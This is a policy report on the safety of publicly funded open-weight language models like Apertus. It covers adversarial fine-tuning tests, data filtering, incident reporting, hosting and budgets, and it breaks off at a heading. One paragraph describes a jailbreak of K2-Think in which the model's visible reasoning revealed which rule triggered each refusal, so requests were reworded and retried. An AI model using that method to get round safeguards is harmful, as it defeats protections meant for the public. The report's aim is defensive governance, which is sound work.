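OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions about the release. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability, a danger level OpenAI had defined in advance. OpenAI's staff tried to do this using the company's advanced training methods, and its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that they had not reached that level. The altered copies did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below High. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance open models' capabilities in biology. On most of the tests, another open model already scored about as well. OpenAI released gpt-oss but did not release the altered copies.

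This was a much harder test than removing a model's refusals and asking it questions. It measured what the model could learn as well as what it already knew, and web access let the model look up facts missing from its training. The result also depends heavily on the testers' skill. OpenAI has some of the world's most experienced trainers of language models, so their failure was informative. If a small university team failed to make its own model dangerous, inexperience might be the reason.

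In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI for making the decision by its own standards and without outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues also report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have since appeared, so OpenAI was right to assume that people would modify the model.

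No state-backed developer discussed so far has described a test of this kind on its own release. The Swiss team came closest when it tested copies of Apertus 1.5 without refusals, but it didn't try to teach them anything new. A basic version would take little compute, since the fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* needed only two chips for less than a day. A public developer could ask a government evaluator whose staff regularly do such work to run a more demanding version. UK AISI researchers, for example, helped run the *Deep Ignorance* experiments.

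Such a test would be most useful if it estimated how much computing, training text and expert time it took to bring the model up to a dangerous level. A ministry could compare that estimate with what criminals are likely to have, whereas it could learn little about next year from a score of 30 percent. The EPFL experiment's result takes this form, as a multiple of the text an attacker would need.

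### Decisions that come before training

A developer cannot add safeguards to copies of a model that people already have. In the next version, the developer can improve the refusals or add circuit breaking, but filtering the pre-training data would require repeating that whole stage of training.

The Apertus team trained version 1.5 from the weights of version 1.0, so it inherits the data choices made for the 2025 model. Xu and colleagues highlight measures that respected website owners' objections, removed personal information and excluded restrictively licensed text. To filter out hazardous biology as thoroughly as O'Brien and colleagues did, the team would have to train a new model from scratch.

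Before pre-training, a public developer therefore has to choose which subjects and languages to filter, how much useful science to give up and who makes those decisions. A list of English search terms won't catch the same facts in Korean or Serbian, and a model that covers 1,000 languages would need a filter that works across at least the major ones. Public institutions may be better placed than companies to find the scientists and linguists this work requires.

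A fully open developer also has to decide what to publish about its filtering. O'Brien and colleagues complain that companies mention filtering without explaining what they removed or whether it worked. A public team could publish its filter, the number of documents removed and the text it kept. It should hold back the removed documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, because a ready-made collection would save an attacker much of the work. The model could keep its status as a digital public good, since the standard calls for the data that developers used, and the team didn't use those documents.

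Governments that adapt a foreign model can't make any of these choices, so the decision that matters is which base model to use. They can favour one whose developer documented its filtering, and they can run a worst-case test on the candidates before choosing.

*Beyond the Binary* counts funders among those responsible for how advanced open models turn out, and a grant agreement gives them influence before pre-training begins. For a model trained from scratch, the funder could withhold money for pre-training until the developer submits a filtering plan. It could also require two small trial models, one with the filter and one without, to show what the filter does. By the usual formula, training two models the size of those in *Deep Ignorance* would take about 4.6 × 10^22 operations, less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the first Apertus 70B.

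The final payment could depend on a worst-case test by someone outside the project. The funder and developer would have to agree beforehand which result would stop publication and what happens to a model that fails. A model that fails could still be useful as a hosted service, which would give the public something for its money.

South Korea could write such terms for its planned frontier-model programme. Any condition on pre-training data would have to be in the first agreements, before the teams start training.

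## Records of use and incidents: what can be done after release

Apertus runs on a national supercomputer, in a telecoms company's data centres, on computers lent to an American nonprofit and on private laptops. Whoever runs a copy decides what to record about its use and when to switch it off. The Swiss project behind Apertus can make these decisions only at its own supercomputing centre. Elsewhere, it depends on others to notice problems, report them and install fixes.

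### Where Apertus runs

The developers left most of the hosting to others. When Apertus 1.0 came out in September 2025, Swisscom, a majority state-owned telecoms company, offered it to business customers. The Public AI Inference Utility opened it to people outside Switzerland, according to the launch press release, EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS's *Apertus* (2025). Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) gives one reason for such arrangements, which is that national supercomputing centres are powerful but "are not set up for 24/7 public inference", meaning answering the public's requests around the clock. Public AI spreads requests across machines donated by public and private partners in several countries. It also serves Singapore's SEA-LION.

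CSCS started its own service alongside version 1.5, but only existing CSCS users can request access. The public still goes to Public AI, which calls itself "the official international deployer for Apertus" in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes how one local copy was made. Artificialy, a company in the canton of Ticino, fine-tuned the first 8-billion-parameter Apertus model in stages, the last using texts translated by people. The canton's computer centre installed the result on its own machines for about 100 employees to test. It replaced a tool based on Mixtral, a model whose full training data the French company Mistral hasn't made public. If the new tool mistranslates a legal term, the cause could be Apertus itself, Artificialy's fine-tuning or the canton's installation.

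Nobody has a complete list of the copies of Apertus. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court and the City of Zurich are running pilots with it, according to an interview published by the software company ti&m. LM Studio's *apertus 2509* recommends 12 gigabytes of graphics memory for the smaller model, so private users can run it on a good gaming computer.

### What a host can log, limit or stop

The supercomputing centre, CSCS, requires a personal key with every request to its service. It can therefore connect a request to an account and cancel the key if someone misuses it.

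Under Public AI's *Terms and Privacy*, users may not commit fraud, write malware, try to defeat a model's safeguards or use the service for social scoring by public authorities. The nonprofit can suspend or close an account at any time, for any reason. It keeps technical logs for up to 90 days and then deletes the raw records. That limit protects privacy but could hamper an investigation. If police trace a fraud to the service four months after it happened, the logs will be gone, although a chat may survive if the user didn't delete it.

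Closing an account has little effect on a determined user. Public AI offers the smaller Apertus 1.5 without a login, and someone banned from the service can download the model instead. The host does reliably control its own copy. It can block requests, take the model offline, or add instructions at the start of each conversation.

Public AI is also a small organisation. It says that it has had no formal security audit and doesn't control how long outside providers keep the prompts it sends them. It promises no minimum level of service and can withdraw the service at any time. That freedom partly helps with incident response, because Public AI could suspend Apertus within minutes without breaching a contract. But the main public outlet for this Swiss public model is an American nonprofit under Massachusetts law, so a Swiss authority would probably have to request a suspension rather than order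 one.

A host that says it has installed a repaired model should be able to prove it. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined whether nine companies that serve their own models let outsiders connect the model that answers a request to the version in the safety report and the content policy for that version. None provided a complete connection.

Even the developers of Apertus found it difficult to check hosts, although this should be easier for Apertus because anyone can run the published weights and compare the answers. In September 2026, Xu and colleagues tested the larger model at five outside hosts and on their own servers. Replies of the same length took between 1.9 and 4.3 seconds. They couldn't properly compare quality, because most of their tests need the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers, and several hosts don't provide them. Limits on the number of requests slowed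 the remaining tests.

### What use policies add

The Apertus weights have an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use and change them for any purpose. People who download them also accept the team's separate usage policy and, according to Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, agree to share their email address and username with the team.

A commenter in *Apertus*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, noticed that the policy contains obligations missing from the Apache licence. Apache 2.0 lets people pass the weights on, so someone who gets a copy from another user may never have agreed to the policy or even seen it.

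People who publish modified copies can choose to ask downloaders to accept the same Swiss policy, as the Hugging Face user andreasmartin does for *Apertus 1.5 8B (text-only conversion)*. But Hugging Face shares the downloaders' contact details with whoever runs the page, so they wouldn't be on the Swiss team's own mailing list.

A host can enforce a policy by closing accounts. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* provides for suspending users and reporting them to the authorities where appropriate. The developer of a downloaded model would first have to learn about the misuse and identify the person responsible. Even companies that can close accounts have disclosed little about enforcement. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reviewed ten leading developers in 2023. All ten published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them and only two gave users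 any justification for enforcement actions. Those figures are three years old, and practice may have improved.

The list of email addresses is probably more useful for incident response than the policy. A criminal can enter a disposable address, but a hospital or a newspaper has no reason to, so the team can warn them about an incident.

### National models on foreign bases

Many national models start from weights that a foreign company published. Of the 40 model projects in the January 2026 CNAS data that disclosed how they were building their models, 23 used an existing base for at least part of the work. Some used several, for a total of 36 disclosed uses. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* attributes 14 of these to Meta's Llama, 7 to Mistral's models, 6 to Google's Gemma, 5 to Alibaba's Qwen and 3 to OpenAI's speech recognition model, Whisper. Llama is the base of national models in Greece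 (Krikri), Taiwan (TAIDE), Chile (Latam-GPT), Indonesia (Sahabat-AI) and Saudi Arabia (ALLaM), among others.

A flaw in Llama could therefore appear in several countries' models at once, though not necessarily in all of them, because the teams started from different versions and trained them further in different ways. Whoever found it would most likely tell Meta or publish it. Meta's use policy for Llama lists separate channels for reporting faults in the model, risky output, security bugs and breaches of the policy. Meta collects contact details from people who download Llama from its website, so it could warn many of them. The licence doesn't oblige it to, so a national team might first hear of the flaw from the press.

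Who can repair a flaw depends on where it comes from. If the model complies too easily with a certain kind of request, the Greek or Indonesian team can train its own version to refuse. If the problem is something Llama learned in pre-training, only Meta has the data to remove it at the source. The national team can suppress the behaviour, switch to another base model and repeat its work, or leave the flaw in place.

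Meta may not produce a corrected base model. Chavez reports in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called the company's newer Muse Spark "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form, and that Alibaba has signalled a similar shift for Qwen. A country can keep using the Llama weights it already has, but it might be maintaining an old model that Meta no longer develops.

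National teams also generally release their models under the base model's licence. If a Greek institute discovered someone misusing Krikri, it might therefore have to ask Meta, which made the base model, to enforce the terms. One easy improvement would be for every national team to state the exact version of its base model and the date it was downloaded. Anyone who read about a flaw in that version would then know which national models to check.

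### Incidents on the public record

Some of the clearest evidence that criminals use open models comes from Britain. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes attackers combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but used no new methods, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

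This evidence is about open models in general. An attacker looking for a free model has little reason to choose Apertus, which Orange Cyberdefense found much less useful for hacking than other common open models. The victim's records also rarely identify the model, because a model running on the attacker's computer leaves no direct trace on the victim's network. A company that hosts its model can search its logs for resold access and close the accounts, but it has no such logs for a model that people download and run themselves.

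The publicly documented incidents with state-backed models are much less serious. In October 2023, Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, published a traditional Chinese model that one of its research groups had built on Llama 2 and a Chinese adaptation of it. Users soon found that the model gave its country's national day as 1 October, which is the People's Republic of China's, and its country's leader as Xi Jinping. Academia Sinica blamed training material from mainland China that the researchers had converted to traditional characters. It withdrew the model within days and apologised. The developers of the base models couldn't have prevented this, because the Taiwanese group chose the extra training material.

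In January 2025, a consortium led by the French software company Linagora opened a public chatbot based on Lucie, an open model that received money from the state's France 2030 programme. Lucie told users that cows lay edible eggs and got simple multiplication wrong. Linagora took the chatbot offline two days after the launch and admitted that it had released the chatbot too early. The weights remained available for download, which was reasonable in this case because researchers knew they were getting an early model. But it shows that shutting down a faulty service doesn't stop people from using the model behind it.

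K2-Think, an open reasoning model built on Qwen in the United Arab Emirates, is a more relevant case for misuse. Alex Polyakov of the security company Adversa AI got past its safeguards within hours of its release in September 2025. When the model refused a request, its visible reasoning showed which rule had caused the refusal, so Polyakov could reword the request to avoid that rule and try again. The operator of a hosted service could fix this by hiding the reasoning, but someone running a downloaded copy can always read it.

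None of the three cases involved documented injury. They became public because journalists, ordinary users or a security researcher were trying out a new model and wanted to share what they found. A fraudster who uses a national model to write letters has good reason to hide it, and the pensioner who receives one can't tell which model wrote it. The short list of incidents is therefore weak evidence that misuse is rare.

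### How user reports changed the tests

User reports have already led to a new test for Apertus. People who had long conversations with version 1.0, especially if they switched languages, complained that its answers broke down. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks had not measured this. For version 1.5, the team added an automatic check that counts how often the model repeats the same sequences of words. The final smaller model fell into such repetition in 1.1 percent of the tested answers. The final larger model did so in 3.3 percent, down from 11.2 percent after its first stage of fine-tuning.

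The check only partly covers the original complaint. It uses answers to a few benchmarks of varying difficulty, which may include few long conversations that switch between languages. The improved models also came out almost eleven months after version 1.0. That delay may be acceptable for repetitive text, but it would be far too long for a fault that could injure someone.

Manual testing showed that Apertus 1.5 sometimes misidentifies another organisation as its creator, particularly in languages with little training data, which version 1.0 didn't do. The team had checked its fine-tuning data for other developers' identities and suspects that the error comes from AI-written text on the web or from reasoning examples that other models produced. This matters for incident reporting because a user who asks the model where to send a complaint could end up writing to the wrong company.

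### Where to report a flaw

The public summary of Apertus's training data lists the Swiss National AI Institute (2026), which ETH Zurich and EPFL set up, as the model's provider. The summary gives a general email address that also appears on the model card. The card, which also links to the project's contact page, lists no separate security contact and gives no deadline for a reply. People also use the general address to request the removal of personal data or copyrighted text, so an urgent warning could wait behind routine requests. A dedicated address and a public page of past warnings would cost very little.

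The existing update advice was written with privacy in mind. Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509*, the card for a version 1.0 model, told users to check every six months for a filter that would remove personal data from the model's answers. No filter was available then, and there is still none for version 1.5. Swiss AI now promises new weights at least twice a year and strongly advises users to update every six months. If users follow that advice exactly and fixes appear at random times, they will run a faulty version for an average of three months after a fix comes out, and some for up to six.

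National cyber response teams are the most developed outside channel for reporting problems. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre takes reports from the public, helps researchers and software makers agree on when to disclose a flaw, and can assign numbers in the CVE catalogue. It would be a natural place to report a bug in the code that loads Apertus. Judging whether a model's chemistry instructions would work takes different expertise, which Switzerland has at Spiez Lab. The centre could pass such reports to the lab, but the two would need to agree on this before an emergency.

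The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, from 2025, sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, covering what happened, the harm and the AI system involved. If countries used the same form, an official in Athens could see that a problem with Krikri resembled one in Jakarta, provided both reports named the base model. The OECD also distinguishes an incident, which has caused harm, from a hazard, which plausibly could. That distinction helps with the gap Estonia discovered in 2017, when its reporting rules didn't cover a dangerous flaw that nobody had exploited. But the framework is voluntary, and it doesn't provide anyone to investigate incidents or write fixes.

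Coordinated disclosure is a closer fit for open models. In software security, the person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and gives it time to prepare a fix before publishing. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting this to AI, with standard forms for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and shared infrastructure for passing a report to everyone it might affect. For national models, the shared infrastructure matters most. A trick that defeats Llama's refusals may also work on ALLaM, TAIDE and Krikri, and a researcher shouldn't have to find the right person in each country.

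Private disclosure depends on the maker being able to protect people before the flaw becomes public. With an open model, the waiting period gives hosts time to block the flaw and developers who have adapted the model time to retrain. It doesn't protect anyone from people who already have the old weights and want to exploit the flaw.

### A hypothetical case from report to follow-up

In a hypothetical case set in February 2027, a pharmacist in Lugano asks the smaller Apertus 1.5 model, in Italian, how much of a common painkiller to give a child. The model recommends ten times the correct dose, and gives the same answer when the pharmacist rewords the question slightly.

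| Step | Hosted service | Downloaded copies | Main limit for downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Possible | Possible | The user may not know which model or version is running |
| Triage | Possible | Partial | The team may not have the altered weights |
| Warning | Possible | Partial | Some people got the model from somebody else |
| Suspension | Possible | Impossible | Only the person running the copy can stop it |
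| Notice to adapters | Not needed | Partial | Some adapters never named their base model |
| New version | Possible | Partial | The user has to install it |
| Follow-up | Partial | Partial | Nobody can count the old copies still in use |

The pharmacist emails the project with the question, the answer and the version number. If the model ran on a laptop, the developers could learn of the problem only from this email. A staff member has to recognise that the email is urgent and forward it to someone who can test the model.

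The team then tries to reproduce the answer. Open weights help a good deal here, because the team has the same file as the pharmacist and doctors elsewhere can repeat the test. The developers already keep the models from each stage of training and compare their answers to the same prompts, which could show whether the fault appeared in fine-tuning or was there from the start. They also have to check for the fault in other languages, with other medicines and in the larger model.

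The cause of an incident may lie outside the model's weights. Before the release of version 1.5, the Swiss hosting company Infomaniak contributed code to speed up image and audio processing. The team's review found that processing several items in one batch changed how the model read them, so the code now handles each item separately. A fine-tuned or shrunk copy can also have its own faults, which the team can't investigate unless the copy's owner shares the altered file.

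Suppose the team confirms within two days that the fault is in the published weights. It puts a notice at the top of the model card, emails everyone who accepted the download terms and asks the national medicines regulator to alert pharmacists. The warning should list the affected versions, the questions that trigger the fault and what to do until a repair is ready. People who got the model through a desktop program or a converted copy may not see the warning unless the program's maker or the copy's publisher passes it on.

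CSCS can switch off the faulty model on its own service the same afternoon. Public AI and Swisscom can do the same if they agree that the problem is serious enough. They might prefer to block only questions about medicine doses, which would inconvenience fewer people. But filters miss unusual wordings, so suspending the whole model is safer until someone has tested the filter in Italian. These measures don't affect the copy on the laptop in Lugano, which the pharmacist has to delete by hand.

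Hugging Face lists many adapted models whose makers named Apertus as the base, so the team can start there when contacting adapters. It needs to contact the developers of medical models first. Ticino's translators probably don't use their tool for medical advice, but the canton should still find out whether the fault affects version 1.0, on which the tool was built. The person on the mailing list might be an engineer who has since left Artificialy, so the canton's contract should require the company to pass on safety notices.

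The team retrains the model on correct answers about doses. Before publishing the new weights, it has to repeat its automatic checks, about 65 of which cover compatibility, and the manual review that can block a release. Rushing these checks would be risky, because a correction for painkillers could make answers about other medicines worse. The project also publishes 16 compact models, Apertus Mini, and has to test those as well. Adapters then repeat their own fine-tuning on the corrected weights. A hospital that depends on its model might not finish for months, and would need to stop using the model for dosing questions until then.

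To follow up, the team can ask hosts and known adapters to confirm that they have updated, and it can test the public services itself with the pharmacist's questions. Download figures show how many people fetched the new file but not how many still use the old one. Six months later, the team should send a second warning and publish an account of what went wrong, so that other developers can test for the same mistake.

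This response would probably protect most people, because users don't want to poison a child. Suppose instead that a chemist reported that the same model, with its refusals removed, could guide someone through making a nerve agent. The team could still confirm the finding, and the hosts could still suspend the model. But a detailed public warning would reveal the ability to people who hadn't known about it, so the chemist's report should stay confidential. A corrected version wouldn't help, and taking down the download pages would only slow people who didn't have the model yet. The project might help most by alerting the police and the companies that sell the ingredients, who could watch for suspicious purchases whichever model a buyer had used.

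## Budgets and institutional proposals: who could hold the duties

A public developer that promises to act on warnings about its model has to pay staff to read them long after launch. Governments usually publish a single total for a model project, so it is hard to tell whether any money is left for testing and repairs. Advocates of "public AI", meaning AI that public institutions fund and answer for, have proposed ways to sustain funding. Most of their proposals began with concerns about access and national independence, so readers have to work out who would hold the safety duties under each.

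### Published budgets

The Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme that produced Apertus, started in December 2023 with more than 10 million GPU-hours on a national supercomputer. A GPU-hour is an hour's use of one of the chips that train and run AI models. The ETH Domain, the federal group of institutions that includes ETH Zurich and EPFL, has added CHF 20 million. Swisscom (2025) says it also contributes as a partner but gives no amount.

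That money pays for much more than Apertus. The initiative has ten research areas and planned to allocate another 10 to 20 million GPU-hours through open calls in 2026. Large grants last one year and small ones six months, which suits an experiment better than a duty that lasts as long as people use a model.

The main training run for the first Apertus took about 6 million GPU-hours, which EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS call an underestimate because it leaves out failures and downtime. Continued pretraining for version 1.5 probably took about 1 million more. The larger model's extra 2 trillion tokens would take 0.8 million hours at the first run's pace, and the smaller model's extra 4 trillion would take 0.2 million at the 5,474 tokens per second per chip that Xu and colleagues report for an early stage. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a smaller Italian model, assumes a price of €2 per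 GPU-hour. At that price, the initiative's first 10 million hours were worth €20 million, about as much as the ETH Domain's contribution. Their real value was probably higher, since the Swiss chips are newer than those in the Italian calculation.

OpenEuroLLM received nearly €40 million for three years, in addition to supercomputer time (Tarkowski and Sieker, 2026, *European Public AI*). The Dutch model GPT-NL has a smaller budget of €13.5 million, which the national enterprise agency gave to TNO, the research organisation leading the work. It isn't clear whether everyone will be able to download GPT-NL's weights, but its costs are a useful comparison. The team has 25 developers, according to TechRadar's *The Netherlands' ambitious homegrown AI model enters the real world*. If each costs €150,000 a year with overheads, staff costs alone would use up the budget in about three and a half years.

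The Dutch GPT-NL project began in late 2023. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* describes trials at five organisations and plans for a commercial roll-out in the second half of 2026. The interior ministry is leading the next phase, which includes more testing, according to the Dutch government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026). The change of ministry is a good time to decide who will pay for upkeep.

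Government evaluators have budgets of a similar size. In 2024 Canada promised its AI Safety Institute C$50 million over five years, roughly €6 million a year, for research as well as testing. The UK started with more, giving £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became UK AISI.

In the table, "no figure" means that the published budget doesn't state one.

| Body | Public money | Computing in kind | Staff | Safety | Work after release |
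|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative, including Apertus | CHF 20 million | More than 10 million GPU-hours | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| OpenEuroLLM | Nearly €40 million over three years | More than 10 million GPU-hours | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| GPT-NL | €13.5 million | No figure | 25 developers, no salary figure | No figure | No figure |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | No figure | No figure | The whole budget | Not applicable |

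The clearest figure for work after release comes from Public AI, which hosts Apertus. Its *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) announced more than 115,000 GPU-hours for serving the model, spread over 20 computing clusters in at least five countries. At €2 an hour, that is about €230,000. EPFL promises regular new versions of Apertus over the coming years but names no budget for them. The Swiss and Dutch teams both test their models, so they must be spending something on safety, but a parliament couldn't tell from these totals whether that spending was enough or had been cut.

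### What the duties might cost in a year

This rough estimate is for a public developer with one family of models about the size of Apertus, and uses the €2 price and the €150,000 salary cost from above. The computing figures for a repaired version are based on two real projects. In the low case, the team repeats only the post-training, which took about 4,000 GPU-hours for *EngGPT2*. In the high case, it repeats something like the continued pretraining of Apertus 1.5, which took an estimated 1 million GPU-hours. The staff numbers, the outside testers' fees and the computing for tests are guesses.

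| Yearly item | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Testing staff | 3 people, €450,000 | 8 people, €1,200,000 |
| Outside testers | €100,000 | €500,000 |
| Computing for tests | 10,000 GPU-hours, €20,000 | 100,000 GPU-hours, €200,000 |
| Response desk | 2 people, €300,000 | 6 people, €900,000 |
| Staff for one repaired version | 1 person for a year, €150,000 | 5 people for a year, €750,000 |
| Computing for one repaired version | 4,000 GPU-hours, €8,000 | 1 million GPU-hours, €2,000,000 |
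| Total | €1,028,000 | €5,550,000 |

Two people can run a desk during office hours, and six are enough to keep someone on call day and night. The estimate leaves out hosting, legal costs and compensation for anyone the model harms.

In the low case, almost nine-tenths of the money goes on salaries, so the price of computing hardly matters. In the high case, about two-fifths goes on computing. Doubling the price of GPU-hours would add €28,000 to the low total and €2.2 million to the high total. GPU-hours could also be cheaper. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a multinational public AI company, budgets about $150,000 for 100,000 hours. If the fault lay in the original training data and the team had to start again, computing would cost at least €12 million, and the high total would pass €15 million.

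OpenEuroLLM gets about €13 million a year, so the low case would take 8 percent of that and the high case about 42 percent. An ordinary year would probably fall between the two. With the larger staff and a repair that needs only post-training, the total is about €3 million.

Public developers often have generous access to supercomputers, which helps with retraining but doesn't cover the salaries of a response desk. A ministry that wants the duties done therefore has to keep funding salaries after the model is published. Funding announcements contain the least detail about this kind of support.

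### The case for public AI

In economics, a pure public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily stop people from using. A published weights file fits this definition. Running the model doesn't, because a chip busy with one person's question can't answer another's, and its owner can turn people away. *Position*, Tan and colleagues' paper in favour of publicly run AI, therefore calls advanced models "impure public goods".

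They first compare it to a lighthouse. Every ship can see the light, but somebody has to pay for it, and some countries charge shipowners "light dues". They also imagine a library whose books are free to everyone but so numerous that most visitors have to hire a guide to find anything. The books remain a public good, but in practice most visitors can use them only if they can afford a guide.

They want accountable institutions, such as national laboratories, universities and nonprofits, to run models, and conclude that these institutions need public money for hosting, further training and data as well as for the first training run. Companies should also make commitments on openness and safety, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

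The economic argument for public funding is even stronger for safety work than for the models themselves. Everyone who downloads a model benefits from a published test or warning, whether or not they paid for it. A company that hosts an open model has little reason to pay for tests that its competitors get for free, so without public money there will probably be too few tests. Charging users, as light dues charge ships for lighthouses, would be harder because a state could collect fees from people who use its hosted service, but anyone who runs a copy elsewhere would pay nothing.

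Public control doesn't guarantee that a model is safe. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025) ranks projects on a six-level "gradient of publicness" by how accessible they are, what purpose they serve and who controls them. It puts Spain's ALIA at the top because its data, models and computers are all public. Yet Salamandra, which came out of the work on ALIA, carried a warning that it might produce harmful content. A fourth criterion, covering testing and repair, would have made the ranking more useful to a ministry.

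Another difficulty is that some advocates want openness settled in advance. Tarkowski and Sieker want the EU's planned frontier models to be "permanently open", as a principle the Commission can't negotiate away. They have a good reason, since a company could otherwise take public money and then close its model. But if a funder promises publication before anyone has tested the model, a bad test result can't stop the release. The promise could instead guarantee public access, through a hosted service if the weights turned out too dangerous to publish.

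### A public utility

Tan, Jackson and colleagues describe how an AI developer could operate like an electricity or water company. In many countries, a private company owns the power lines, and a regulator lets it earn a fixed return on what it has invested in them. An AI utility would earn its return on computers and datasets. In exchange, it would have to offer everyone affordable access to a hosted model. A national commission would supervise the utility's prices and publish the utility's costs.

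A small charge on the utility's revenue would pay for independent audits of reliability, bias and misuse risk. This arrangement follows the example of NERC, which sets and enforces reliability standards for North America's power grid. Because AI models become outdated quickly, the utility could recover its investment over two or three years instead of the decades usual for a power line.

The utility would carry all three duties for its own service. On paper this is the strongest of the proposals, because the utility would have staff, computers and a steady income, and the commission could threaten its licence. But the income is not assured. With a charge of 1 percent, the utility would need €57 million in yearly revenue to cover even the low testing budget above. And if it published its weights, which can be copied, unlike a water company's pipes, a competitor could host the same model without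 paying the charge.

Tan, Jackson and colleagues suggest that a regulator could tie new investment returns to "open-weights releases or independent audits". The "or" would let a utility earn its return by publishing a model that no outsider had audited. The regulator should require the audit first and make publication depend on the result.

They let each country decide whether it wants a utility, and they admit that regulators can grow too close to the companies they supervise. To counter this, they propose rotating the commissioners and publishing all cost data.

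### An Airbus for AI

*Airbus for AI* mainly proposes a joint company for countries that can't compete with American and Chinese developers on their own. European governments did something similar in aviation from the late 1960s by pooling money and dividing aircraft manufacturing between countries. The AI company would train the base models, and a national body in each country would adapt them to local languages, run them in local data centres and deal with the public. Tan, Jackson and colleagues compare these national bodies to flag-carrier airlines.

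They suggest starting with a few laboratories, perhaps four, because a consortium of twenty would have too many research agendas. They also reject permanent national quotas, which would give each country a share of the work whether or not it was good at it. They cite as warnings Gaia-X, a European cloud project that suffered from infighting, and the ITER fusion project, whose delays they link to unsteady political and financial support.

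This structure would divide the safety duties sensibly. The shared company would filter the training data, test the base model and retrain it after a serious fault. National bodies would test it in their own languages, control misuse on their own services and respond to the public. Four countries could share the larger response desk for €225,000 each, and a budget cut in one country wouldn't close it. The joint institute behind X-Road already maintains shared government software in this way.

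The AI proposal's weak point is that it borrows aviation's industrial arrangement without a common outside regulator. Aviation regulators certify each aircraft design before it carries passengers and can ground it afterwards. The proposal's utility commissions would be national and optional, so a country without one could publish a joint model that its partners' regulators had objected to. The founding agreement could prevent this by requiring every member's consent before the company published any weights.

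The proposal includes a planned shutdown if the company fails to grow. That is sensible for taxpayers, but people would keep using the old models after the shutdown. The members could set aside money up front to keep a small desk open then. At €300,000 a year, five years would cost €1.5 million.

### Release tiers tied to demonstrated safety

*Beyond the Binary* proposes that developers show a model is safe enough before opening it. They could post models below agreed danger thresholds online for anyone. For a riskier model with scientific value, they would give the weights only to approved researchers, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank release sensitive records. Developers could also let researchers experiment with a model in a "sandbox" on the developer's computers, without giving them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any level of openness.

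AI safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds and test methods. A developer could then present a "safety case", which sets out a precise claim about the model, the evidence for it and the reasoning that connects them. UK AISI has worked on this method. Specialists would help define the dangers, as a scientific board already does for the international chemical weapons treaty.

Of the four designs, this one most directly addresses the problem that nobody can recall a published model, because testing happens while the developer can still decide not to publish. It also separates the developer, who supplies the evidence, from the institute, which sets the threshold. But the proposal includes no budget for the institutes. Developers are expected to invest in the restricted access themselves, and there is much less detail on who would answer warnings or issue repairs after release. Developers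 can also ignore the tiers until a law or funding contract adopts them.

Releasing weights only to approved researchers can fail too. Meta did this with its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. A sandbox is safer for a model that could do serious damage, because researchers can use the model without holding a copy.

### Conditions in grants and procurement

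A ministry could start sooner by putting duties into contracts it already signs. Tan and colleagues want public funders to require access for auditors, keep numbered copies of each version and stop the body that supplies the computers from being the one evaluated. They cite a four-level scale of AI audits. Level 1 resembles current practice, in which outsiders do limited tests with limited access, and level 4 would be thorough enough to support an international treaty. They think public funding could make level 3 or 4 normal, though level 4 seems excessive for a small translation model.

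European funders already set conditions on how developers release models. In 2025 the EU's Large AI Grand Challenge awarded four companies €1 million and 8 million computing hours. Each had 12 months to release a model under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or publish its research findings. A future round could also require a safety test before release and a named contact afterwards.

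Public buyers can later add pressure for developers to publish safety evaluations. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* recommends that public bodies choosing between equally capable products prefer the one with published safety evaluations. It notes that EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year, though most of that is unrelated to AI. It also advises against forcing public bodies to buy open models where closed ones work much better.

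The same submission suggests giving open projects priority on European supercomputers. This could conflict with its support for release tiers, because a team that gets extra computing for promising to publish has a strong reason to judge its own model safe to release. The supercomputing centres could give priority to teams that agree to accept the results of outside testing.

Under a contract, the developer or supplier holds the duties, and the funder or buyer can withhold payment. The funder or buyer loses that power when the contract ends. A ministry could hold back part of the grant to pay for later work. A tenth of OpenEuroLLM's budget, for example, would cover the low case for almost four years.

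| Design | Evaluation | Misuse control | Incident response | Weakest condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public utility | The utility and independent auditors | The utility, on its own service | The utility | Lasting money, if people use free copies elsewhere |
| Multinational consortium | The joint company and national bodies | The joint company in training, national bodies on their services | National bodies, with repairs from the joint company | An outside authority |
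| Release tiers | The developer and an AI safety institute | The developer, by limiting access | Nobody in particular | Lasting money for institutes and repairs |
| Grants and procurement | The developer and an outside auditor | The developer or supplier | The developer or supplier | Money and authority after the contract ends |

The designs could work together. A consortium, for instance, could accept release tiers as a condition of its grant.

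### Do national models waste money?

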